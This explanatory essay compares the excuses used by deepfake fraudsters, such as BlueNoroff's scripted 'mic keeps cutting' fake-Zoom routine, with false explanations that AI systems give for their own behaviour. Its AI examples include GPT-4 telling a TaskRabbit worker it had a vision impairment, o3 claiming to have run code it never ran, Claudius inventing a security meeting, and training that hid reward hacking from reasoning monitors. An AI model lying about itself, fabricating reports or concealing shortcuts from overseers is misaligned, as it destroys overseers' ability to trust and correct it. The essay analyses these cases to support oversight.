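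Both halves would read the same words, so style could not explain a difference between them. Comparing the verdicts on people with the verdicts on models would show whether the backstory had changed the judges' criterion (c), their sensitivity (d′) or both. Conversations from GPT-4.5 without its persona would be especially useful, because they would show whether a backstory can help messages pass as human when they don't already sound like a teenager's.

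AI judges would be a poor substitute for people in this experiment. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken conversations, found that nine AI models judged 45% of dialogues correctly on average, compared with 73% for people.

Someone reading a transcript cannot follow up a suspicious answer as a participant can. A live version could give the model the style instructions, the backstory, both or neither. It could also ask some human players to act as introverted 19-year-olds, since Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if given the same instructions.

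### An excuse made up during the conversation

ELIZA, PARRY and Goostman relied on characters their designers had chosen in advance. In a test before its release in March 2023, GPT-4 made up an excuse when asked a direct question. OpenAI described the episode in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with the model.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. During the test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle.

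The testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud. It wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the answer.

The worker had noticed the right oddity, and the excuse explained it well because people with poor sight do struggle with picture puzzles. This resembles explaining away, but OpenAI's account does not establish that the worker believed the excuse. Someone doing a small paid job might have solved the puzzle anyway. One conversation also cannot show how often such an excuse would work.

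The testers had arranged much of the situation. According to OpenAI, they connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and pass tasks to copies of itself, and gave it a small budget. The Alignment Research Center later explained that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the web browser for the model. But neither organisation reported that the testers had suggested the vision impairment. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at the larger task of copying itself and gathering resources.

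## How have impostors used bad connections and other excuses?

Fraudsters have used excuses much like GPT-4's to steal money and break into companies' computers. Police, reporters and security firms have documented many of these frauds, mainly to explain how the theft happened. They often record what the impostor said, but much less often whether the victim noticed a fault, believed the excuse or would have complied anyway.

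### Lips that don't match the words

In a romance scam, someone pretends to love the victim online and then asks for money. The victim usually wants a video call at some point. Romance Scams Now's *Scammer Techniques*, a guide from a victims' group, describes how scammers fake the call with a recorded video of somebody else. Most claim that their microphone isn't working and type their side of the conversation. Others remove the recording's sound and talk over it, so the lips don't match the words, "but there is always an excuse for that".

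A slow connection is the obvious excuse for a voice that doesn't match the speaker's lips, because sound and picture drift apart on genuine calls too. But a delay shifts the words a little earlier or later than the lips, whereas the words of someone talking over an unrelated recording won't match the lips at any delay. A victim who noticed this would have good reason to reject the excuse, though few people would think to check during an affectionate call.

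The excuse of a broken microphone lets the scammer avoid speaking, which could give them away. Scammers also keep the calls short because victims are more likely to become suspicious in long ones. The guide describes a general pattern rather than a particular case, so it doesn't show how many victims accepted the excuse and how many hung up.

Burgess (2024), in *The Real-Time Deepfake Romance Scams Have Arrived*, reported for WIRED on scammers called the Yahoo Boys, who film themselves using software to swap their faces live. Some of their fakes are obvious, but WIRED suggests that a phone screen and an unstable connection may mask the flaws, especially after months of courtship (quoted in Doug Belshaw's *Real-time deepfake videos for fun and exploitation*). This is plausible, but it is the reporter's inference. According to the AI Incident Database, WIRED could not identify the victims or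 establish how often the scammers had used deepfakes.

A good enough face swap may need no excuse. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes a Skype call in which a young man appears to an elderly woman as a much older man with a greying beard. He compliments her looks and she laughs. In the article's account, he doesn't apologise for the picture, and she gives no sign of seeing anything wrong with it.

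### BlueNoroff's broken microphones

BlueNoroff, a hacking group that steals cryptocurrency for the North Korean government, uses sound problems to persuade people to install harmful software. In a case that the security firm Huntress published in June 2025, an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation joined a Zoom meeting that an outside contact had arranged weeks before. Deepfakes of several of the foundation's leaders were on the call. When the employee's microphone didn't work, the fake leaders said the employee needed to download a Zoom extension. The employee downloaded it, and the hackers got into the computer.

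This excuse is harder to doubt than a caller's complaint about hotel wifi, because the employee could see that the microphone wasn't working. But the meeting link led to a fake Zoom site the hackers controlled, so they could have caused the fault themselves. Not having a working microphone also made it harder for the employee to question the supposed leaders, although Huntress doesn't report that the employee had doubts.

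By July 2026 the security firm JUMPSEC had obtained the code behind the group's fake meeting pages and reconstructed the routine. A hacker joins the meeting as a silent video of someone the target may recognise. Within three seconds the target receives a message asking whether they can hear. Four seconds later, a second message begins "Weird, my mic keeps cutting" and says outdated Zoom software is the cause. A fake update notice soon follows.

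The video is a recording, so it could not hold a conversation even if it had sound. The microphone excuse makes this seem innocent and then gives the target a reason to install something. The excuse doesn't quite make sense, because a colleague whose microphone keeps cutting out would normally have to fix it themselves, so the message adds that a prompt will appear on the target's side too. The update notice appears about ten seconds after the hacker joins, which leaves the target little time to question the excuse.

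JUMPSEC's findings show that the hackers planned the excuse, but not that victims believed it. The meetings also looked trustworthy for other reasons. In two attempts JUMPSEC examined, the invitation came from the hijacked Telegram account of a real industry contact, and one target had met that contact at a dinner.

In January 2026, someone at a North American cryptocurrency company clicked a fake Zoom link three times in four minutes. Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* describes this as consistent with a person who thinks Zoom is malfunctioning. The clicks are limited but useful evidence, because the company's systems recorded them at the time, whereas most victims describe their thinking afterwards. But repeated clicks could also mean that a page was slow to load.

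Jason Saayman maintains axios, a piece of code that many other programs use. In March 2026, hackers posing as a company's founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a Microsoft Teams meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the meeting, he was told that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the software he was offered because "i presumed it was something to do with teams", according to his account, which Solar Designer (2026) reproduces in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list. The hackers then used his account to publish harmful versions of axios. The Hacker News (2026) links the attack to a group called UNC1069. Inman and Hernandez (2026) say in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* that this group overlaps with BlueNoroff.

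Saayman had an innocent explanation for the update notice, and he acted on it. But he doesn't mention an odd voice or face, and he said everything had looked legitimate and professional, so his account isn't evidence that the excuse made him overlook a fake person.

Victims can be wrong about having seen a deepfake. The security firm Kaspersky studied similar meetings, in which hackers replayed videos and asked people to update their software to fix an audio problem, IT-Online reported. According to Kaspersky's research, reposted on Poliverso, many victims at first thought they had seen deepfakes. The videos were real webcam footage of earlier victims, which the hackers had secretly recorded, so looking for traces of AI would have been useless. Arctic Wolf later found both real recordings and videos with AI-generated faces among the hackers' files, so a victim who remembers a deepfake could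 also be right. Inman and Hernandez investigated another case with staged audio trouble and could not verify the victim's report of a deepfake.

The Hacker News reported that Eugene Vyborov, who runs the company Ability AI, joined a supposed Zoom meeting where the audio "wasn't connecting" and landed on a help page with commands to run. He stopped there and insisted on moving to Google Meet. The callers said that "company policy" prevented it, and minutes later they deleted the whole chat and disappeared.

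Vyborov didn't have to work out whether the sound problem was real, because moving to Google Meet would have fixed a real fault and also taken the meeting off the hackers' website. The callers needed a second excuse to avoid moving, and it was less convincing because it made the sound problem harder to solve.

### Arup's one-way meeting

In January 2024 a finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup reported to Hong Kong police having paid fraudsters about HK$200 million (roughly $26 million) after a video meeting. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, says the fraud began when someone posing as the chief financial officer in the UK emailed the worker an invitation to a meeting about confidential transactions. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that, according to police, everyone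 else at the meeting was fake.

The fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so there was no conversation. The supposed finance chief gave instructions, ended the meeting "under some pretext", in the government's words, and then sent further instructions by message. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the worker recalled the finance chief giving instructions for most of the meeting and ending it in a hurry.

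In these accounts, the meeting was odd because nobody responded to the worker. They don't mention a frozen picture or an apology for the connection. A busy executive giving confidential orders could make the lack of response seem normal without an excuse, but this is an inference, because the accounts don't say whether it bothered the worker.

Leaving early looks more like a way to avoid being tested. A recording can't answer a question, so the fraudsters had to end the meeting before the worker insisted on asking one. The government's reply shows that they gave an excuse for leaving, but not what the excuse was or whether it mattered.

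The worker at first suspected phishing. According to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, he put his doubts aside because the other people in the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues. He seems to have trusted false evidence that the request was genuine, rather than an innocent explanation for a fault. The finance chief's authority, the secrecy and the apparent presence of colleagues could explain the payments without any cover story. Calling the real finance chief before paying would have exposed the fraud, however convincing the meeting looked.

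Fraudsters can sometimes keep a fake meeting going for a long time. In May 2024, another fraudster posing as a finance chief spent nearly 30 minutes on a video meeting with an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong, and the employee transferred nearly HK$4 million. The government's reply mentions no excuse in this case.

### The unfamiliar number at Ferrari

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender asked for help with a secret acquisition, but the messages came from an unfamiliar number and had a different profile picture. Lepido (2024) reports in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* that a caller convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent then explained the unfamiliar number by saying the matter was so confidential that it required a different phone.

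The secrecy made the strange request seem normal and explained the strange number, but it did not explain the sound of the voice. The executive was already suspicious, and he became more so when he began to hear slight mechanical intonations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* also reports slight inconsistencies in tone during a follow-up call.

The executive may have noticed the voice only because the request had already seemed unusual. Distler similarly found that some people checked an email's address only after its request had bothered them.

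The executive apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days before. The caller hung up. Confidentiality could explain a new phone number, but not why Vigna would have forgotten the book. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

### A daughter's voice in distress

In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, answered a call from an unknown number. Arshad reports that a man told her a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter having a panic attack and saying that she loved her mother and was scared. Then the voice cut off.

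If a cloned voice had sounded wrong, Del Mastro could have put it down to fear, because frightened people don't sound like themselves. Crying could also have hidden faults in the clone, and the clip lasted only a moment. But she recalled it as simply her daughter's voice, and Arshad does not report that she noticed anything strange. It is therefore only an inference from the situation that crying hid faults or that she attributed them to fear.

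The man's orders are better evidence that he was keeping Del Mastro from checking. He told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and said she had to act at once. She followed instructions for five hours and sent $5,400 to Mexico. She called her daughter directly only after her daughter failed to appear at the agreed grocery store; her daughter had been at work the whole time.

A parent who thought the call was probably fake might still pay $5,400 in case a kidnapper really was threatening to kill their child. The fear in this case may therefore have mattered much more as a threat than as an excuse for the voice sounding wrong.

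### Which effects have evidence behind them?

The table sorts the cases by how the poor signal or the excuse may have helped the impostor. "Documented" means someone reported what the impostor said or did, not that it fooled the victim.

| Case | Masking | Explaining away | Test avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scams | Inferred: weak connections may hide flaws | Documented as a general pattern: excuses for mismatched lips | Documented as a general pattern: a "broken" microphone |
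| BlueNoroff | No direct evidence | Documented excuse for missing sound; its effect is inferred | Documented in one attempt: refusal to change platform |
| Arup | No direct evidence | Inferred: rank and secrecy made the lack of conversation seem normal | Documented excuse for leaving; its purpose is inferred |
| Ferrari | No direct evidence | Documented excuse for the phone number, which failed | The caller hung up without offering an excuse |
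| Kidnapping call | Inferred: crying may have hidden faults | Inferred: fear could account for a strange voice | Documented orders not to speak; their purpose is inferred |

Test avoidance may look more common than it is because victims can remember and report a refusal, but not a fault that a bad connection masked. To find masking in a real fraud, an investigator would need a recording of the call as the victim received it, and ideally also the picture from before the connection degraded it.

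### The calls nobody records

We can't tell how often excuses work, even from the documented cases. Suppose hackers use the microphone story on 1,000 people and 20 install the software. An investigator who meets only those 20 will find that every victim heard the excuse, but this would be true even if the excuse had put off more people than it persuaded, because the hackers used it on everyone. To measure its effect, the investigator would also need to know how many people install the software when they hear a different story or none.

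Failed attempts usually become public only by chance. Vyborov posted about his on LinkedIn, and somebody told Bloomberg about the call to Ferrari. The Hacker News reported in 2026 that other software maintainers came forward about failed attempts involving a fake audio error only after the attack on axios became public. People who had ignored the invitation would have had even less to report.

Arctic Wolf identified 100 targets besides the victim it was investigating, using material on the hackers' servers. This sample is broader than one drawn only from people who call a security firm for help, but it still leaves out those who turned down the meeting and left no photograph or video behind.

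The records also leave out honest calls, because people don't hire a security firm when a real colleague's microphone keeps cutting out. So we can't tell from them whether impostors give this excuse more often than honest people do. A request to install software during the call may be a much better warning sign than the microphone trouble, since honest colleagues presumably have sound problems far more often than they send each other software to fix them.

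The hackers were using audio problems in mid-2025 and still had them in the script in July 2026, which is some evidence that their routine works. Jamie Levy of Huntress told The Hacker News in 2025 that different groups were using such techniques because "these techniques work". But the audio problem is also how the hackers get people to install the software, so they would need some such story even if it didn't make the fake people more believable.

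### Will better fakes need excuses?

A deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) argued that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" and that most of the audible signs of a fake had disappeared. Fake video is improving too. In 2026, a reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tested Haotian AI, face-swapping software that its sellers market to scammers, on a live Teams call. The fake face stayed convincing while the reporter pinched their cheek, covered their nose and stroked their chin.

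This was a demonstration, and a fraudster with other tools or a poor connection might produce a less convincing fake. But an impostor whose fake is clean enough won't need an excuse for poor video quality.

Better face-swap software would also make a glitch less informative. In the accountant's invented example, a glitch raised the chance of an impostor from 1% to 11%. If the software improved until it caused a visible fault on only 5% of calls, no more than an ordinary line does, a glitch would raise the chance to 1.9%. A clean picture would also be less reassuring, lowering the chance from 1% to 0.95% instead of 0.4%.

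The accountant would then be right to give less weight to glitches, whether or not the caller offered an excuse. It would still be a mistake to treat a clean picture as proof that the caller was genuine.

Impostors with convincing pictures and voices still have other oddities to explain. The voice at Ferrari was convincing, but the caller still had to explain the new number and couldn't answer the question about the book. As fakes improve, impostors may make fewer excuses about the connection and more about why they are using a new phone, can't remember a conversation or mustn't involve anyone else.

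Excuses also let impostors manage with simpler fakes. BlueNoroff was still using silent recordings in July 2026, after 404 Media had shown that software could swap a face convincingly in a live call. By blaming a broken microphone for the silence, the hackers avoid needing an impersonator who can answer questions, and they can play the same recording to one target after another.

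## Can an AI system's explanation of its own odd behaviour be trusted?

An impostor who blames a broken microphone knows why there is no sound, but an AI system may produce a convincing explanation of its own mistake without having any information about the cause. The overseer has one advantage over the accountant. The system's messages, notes and actions are usually on record, so the overseer can sometimes compare the explanation with what happened.

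### An April Fool's joke that nobody played

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves.

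On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

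Then Claudius noticed the date. Its notes described a meeting at which security staff said that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, and nobody had played such a joke. Claudius gave employees the joke as its explanation and went back to running the shop.

The explanation was plausible because Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees who had tried to make it misbehave from the start. But the odd behaviour began on the afternoon of 31 March, the day before April Fool's Day, and anyone could have asked the security team whether the meeting had happened. An overseer who had just watched the system recover might not have asked, because the recovery made the explanation seem right.

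The recovery is poor evidence that Claudius's explanation was true, though. Anthropic suggests that the date gave Claudius a way out of its confusion, and a false story could do that as well as a true one. The company says it does not understand what triggered the episode. It mentions that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive (for example, it had told Claudius that it was using email when its messages went through Slack), but it has not shown that this was the cause.

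### The prime number that o3 lost

The research lab Transluce found a longer run of excuses when it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), a user asked for a random 512-bit prime, a number of about 154 digits. The model supplied a number and claimed to have found it by running Python code, although it had no tool for doing so. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error. When the user then asked for the correct number, it replied that the program had closed and the original was lost.

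The claimed copying error is a cover story because it offers an innocent cause for the wrong number. The claim that the program had been closed is more like test avoidance, since it leaves the user with nothing further to check. Both excuses would be reasonable from a human programmer, who might well miscopy a long number or close a window too soon. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

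The user could test the number without believing anything o3 said about it. Testing o3's story was harder, because a user who didn't know which tools it had could not have ruled out that it ran some code. Transluce's testers knew which tools it had, so they could call the story an invention rather than a mistake about details.

One of several possible reasons Transluce offered for the behaviour is that OpenAI's reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but the system discards that text before the user's next message. When the user then asks how o3 found the number, o3 no longer has that reasoning. It can answer "I don't know", or it can claim to have done what someone would usually do to find a large prime. Transluce did not establish that this was the cause, but it found that OpenAI's reasoning models were more likely than OpenAI's other models to falsely claim they had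 used a code tool.

### Carrying the one

Losing access to earlier reasoning would not explain every false account, because a model can also misdescribe a calculation it has only just done. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes research tracing the internal steps by which Claude produces its answers. Asked to add 36 and 59, Claude worked along two paths at once. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total must end in 5. Together they gave 95.

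When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add using whatever internal method gave the right answer. Nothing in that training would make the explanation match the method. If this is right, Claude's account of carrying the 1 describes how people add, and an overseer would get the same account whatever the model had done internally.

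The false account does no harm here, because the answer is right and the school method would also give 95. In a second, more worrying example, the researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a wrong hint about the answer. According to the cross-posted version of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude "decides on the number" first and then finds steps that lead to it. An overseer who read those steps would see an apparent derivation and no sign that Claude had chosen the answer first.

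The method captures only part of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and the researchers needed hours to interpret each one. The traced examples show that a fluent explanation can be wrong about the cause, but there are too few of them to estimate how often that happens.

### How often does written reasoning leave out the cause?

To measure that, researchers need to know the true cause of an answer in advance, and one way is to plant it themselves. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If the model switched to A, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned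 the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* adds that the rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, and that the models disclosed less on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

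If a model mentions a hint in only 25% of the cases where it uses one, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint provides very little reassurance. Suppose that half of a model's answers depend on a hint and that it never mentions a hint it didn't use. Of 200 answers, 100 use the hint, and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of them. Of the 175 answers with no mention, 75, or 43%, still depend on the hint. An overseer who reads the reasoning and finds no mention of the hint can therefore lower their estimate that the answer depends on it only from 50% to 43%.

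The test is hard for the models, however, because they don't need to write about a hint in order to follow it. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks like these, where the model could reach its answer without written reasoning. A model that has to plan a long series of steps may need to write at least some of them down, which would give an overseer a better chance of seeing them.

Tests that use planted hints may also exaggerate the problem in everyday use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked instead for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might argue that one thing is larger than another, then argue the opposite just as fluently when the question is reversed. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

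That is the same Claude model that left out 75% of the hints it used. The two figures are compatible because the 75% covers only answers that a hint had already swayed, while the 0.04% covers ordinary questions, on most of which nothing improper may have influenced the model. An overseer who picks a routine answer at random is closer to the 0.04% case, while one who reads the reasoning because the answer looked odd is closer to the 75% case.

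Newer results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models disclosed influences substantially more often than comparable models without reasoning, though the test used only one kind of hint. The same paper cites work showing that a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. Anthropic has since reported that hint tests no longer work on its newer models, because they no longer follow the hints. That is an improvement in behaviour, but a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, so these tests can't show whether it would disclose something that did influence it.

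Future models may do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. The more a model does this, the less an overseer can learn from its written reasoning, even if that reasoning is accurate.

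### Training that removes the mention and leaves the shortcut

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative without meaning to when they try to stop reward hacking, in which a model learns shortcuts that earn rewards in training without doing the task. For example, it might make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The obvious remedy is to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

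*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the safety report that Google published with the model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for those words would have concluded that hacking was decreasing when it was increasing.

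If we again assume that half of all solutions use a shortcut and that honest solutions never mention one, the chance that a solution with clean reasoning hides a shortcut would rise from about 10% to 27%. For the overseer, this resembles masking more than explaining away, because the reasoning shows no fault to excuse.

This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was weaker evidence than before but still of some use.

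A penalty can have a similar effect even if it doesn't target the content of the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on openly available models, some of which included a standard penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before training. With that penalty, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. One likely reason is that the original model would have written about solving the problem, so reasoning in that style kept the penalty low while the cheating earned the reward.

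In both cases, the training rewarded the model for how its reasoning read, separately from what the model did. An overseer can't detect this from the text alone, because the training changed the text itself.

### When self-reports are accurate

If training can make a model's account of its behaviour less accurate, it might also make it more accurate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts. OpenAI scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the score for the main answer. The scoring therefore does not reward the model for hiding in the confession what it did in the answer.

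*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports results for a version of GPT-5 trained this way, averaged over five tests of how often a model makes things up.

| | Confessed to making something up | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These groups cover about 95% of the answers. The model confessed 93% of the time when it had made something up and about 21% of the time when it had not. In signal detection terms, that is a d′ of about 2.3, with a bias towards confessing.

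The figures look very different from those for hints, partly because the tasks differ. A model can judge whether its answer contains an invented fact by rereading it, much as another reader could. But whether a hint influenced the answer depends on what happened while the model produced it. A confession can therefore be accurate about invented facts without giving any insight into the influence of hints.

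A confession's usefulness also depends on how common inventions are. In these tests, about 44% of the classified answers contained one, and 78% of confessions were correct. If only one answer in a hundred contained an invention, and the system confessed at the same rates as before both when it had invented something and when it hadn't, about 4% of confessions would be correct. An overseer who saw about 22 false confessions for every true one might soon stop reading them. The absence of a confession would be much better evidence that an answer contained no invention, since fewer than one in a thousand such answers would contain one.

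*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* points out that a model won't confess to something it hasn't recognised as wrong. Claudius might have been such a case. If its notes recorded a meeting with the security team, a report based on them would have repeated the story in good faith.

### False, or deceptive?

An overseer can show that an account is false by comparing it with the record, as Anthropic did when it established that the meeting had never happened. Showing that the system was deceptive also requires evidence that it had access to the true information and gave the false account to make someone believe it.

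The best evidence that a false explanation was a deliberate lie would be a plan to deceive. OpenAI had one for GPT-4's invented vision impairment, because the model's reasoning included a statement that it should make up an excuse. There is no such direct evidence for Claudius. The false meeting appeared in the notes Claudius kept for its own later use, as well as in what it told the employees. That is more consistent with Claudius inventing the meeting and then relying on it than with a lie meant for an audience, although it doesn't rule out a lie.

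The case of o3 is harder to judge because it also invents things when it has nothing to cover up. One user described it claiming to have needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. A person given the same job might truthfully have said that. The story of the lost prime number looks more like a cover-up, since o3 gave a new excuse for each objection, but a model that fills gaps with what a person would probably say would produce both stories.

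Some false statements by AI systems have an obvious purpose even though no plan to make them appears in the system's written reasoning. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows AI agents that sent promotional emails, several of which contained made-up endorsements or user numbers. One Claude model invented testimonials from teachers. Its reasoning at that point contained only a note to include "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" and did not mention whether the figures were real.

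The missing plan is weak evidence either way, because written reasoning can omit a lot and a careless writer could have produced the same note. Researchers could learn more by changing the situation. If the false figures appeared only when they helped the agent's cause, and the same agent reported the true figures when asked privately, that would suggest it had the true figures and withheld them. If it invented figures just as often when they made no difference or hurt its cause, carelessness would be the better explanation. Tracing the model's internal steps, as Anthropic did with addition, might show whether it represented the true figures.

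An overseer deciding whether to accept a piece of work can rely no more on a mistaken explanation than on a deceptive one. The difference matters afterwards, because giving a model access to its own logs could correct an explanation it had pieced together without them, but would give a deceptive model better material for a false one.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Knowing that an explanation may be false helps an overseer only if it changes how the explanation affects them. Experiments on this have mostly studied explanations that support an answer, such as a chatbot's reasons for a factual claim, rather than excuses for a fault.

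Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, to see which features of its replies mattered to them. They then ran an experiment with 308 people, varying whether the chatbot's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

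That pattern suggests that explanations change how readily people accept an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People did rely less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

The second finding is only partly encouraging because it depends on the chatbot making a visible mistake. A more capable model would contradict itself less, so its wrong explanations would be harder to spot. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an experiment on news headlines, in which 589 people made 11,780 judgments. False explanations from an AI system changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or unexplained false verdicts did, but they were less persuasive when their logic was visibly faulty.

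Length alone can make an explanation more convincing. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when those explanations were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so an overseer who takes length as a sign of care could be more reassured by explanations that omit it.

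Explanations do not always weaken people's checks on AI outputs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard, people accepted fewer wrong answers if an explanation made the answer easier to check. With easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could check the answer about as easily without it. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

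The experiments may disagree largely because some explanations make an answer easier to check than others do. A reader can trace a path drawn through a maze with a finger, or open a source and read it. A paragraph of plausible reasons gives the reader more to agree with but often no quicker way to find out whether the answer is right.

None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI system's excuse for its own odd behaviour, and people might judge one more or less critically than an ordinary explanation. An overseer who asks for an explanation has already noticed something wrong, and may read it more critically than someone who only wanted an answer. But an excuse also gives the overseer a reason to stop investigating, which an ordinary explanation does not. By the maze studies' reasoning, an overseer should be more likely to catch a false excuse that names something easy to look up.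 One message to the security team would have settled whether Claudius had met with them, but there was no such easy way to check on the program that o3 said it had closed.

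## How should an overseer treat an anomaly that has a ready explanation?

An overseer who rejected every innocent explanation would often be wrong, because software does break. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked at first like ordinary variation in performance. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

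The first bug was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on one type of server, which corrupted some models' output as they produced it. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

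Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates. None of the three bugs alone explained all the complaints. Anthropic also denied that it lowers the quality of its models when demand is high, which would have been a less innocent explanation.

The denial alone proves little, since the company would want people to believe it. The evidence for the compiler bug is stronger, because Anthropic published a test that reproduces it. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, reports that by 12 September the company had deployed a fix for each bug and saw no continuing problems. That also supports the diagnosis, but less strongly, because symptoms can stop for other reasons.

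The first explanation for the bad answers, ordinary variation, was false. The true explanation, three faults, was just as innocent, but an overseer who had accepted the first one would have left those faults running.

### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to a 1993 article on the machine's accidents, reports that one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a minor fault the machine paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed. The error message was often just "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to these messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. Her training had also led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

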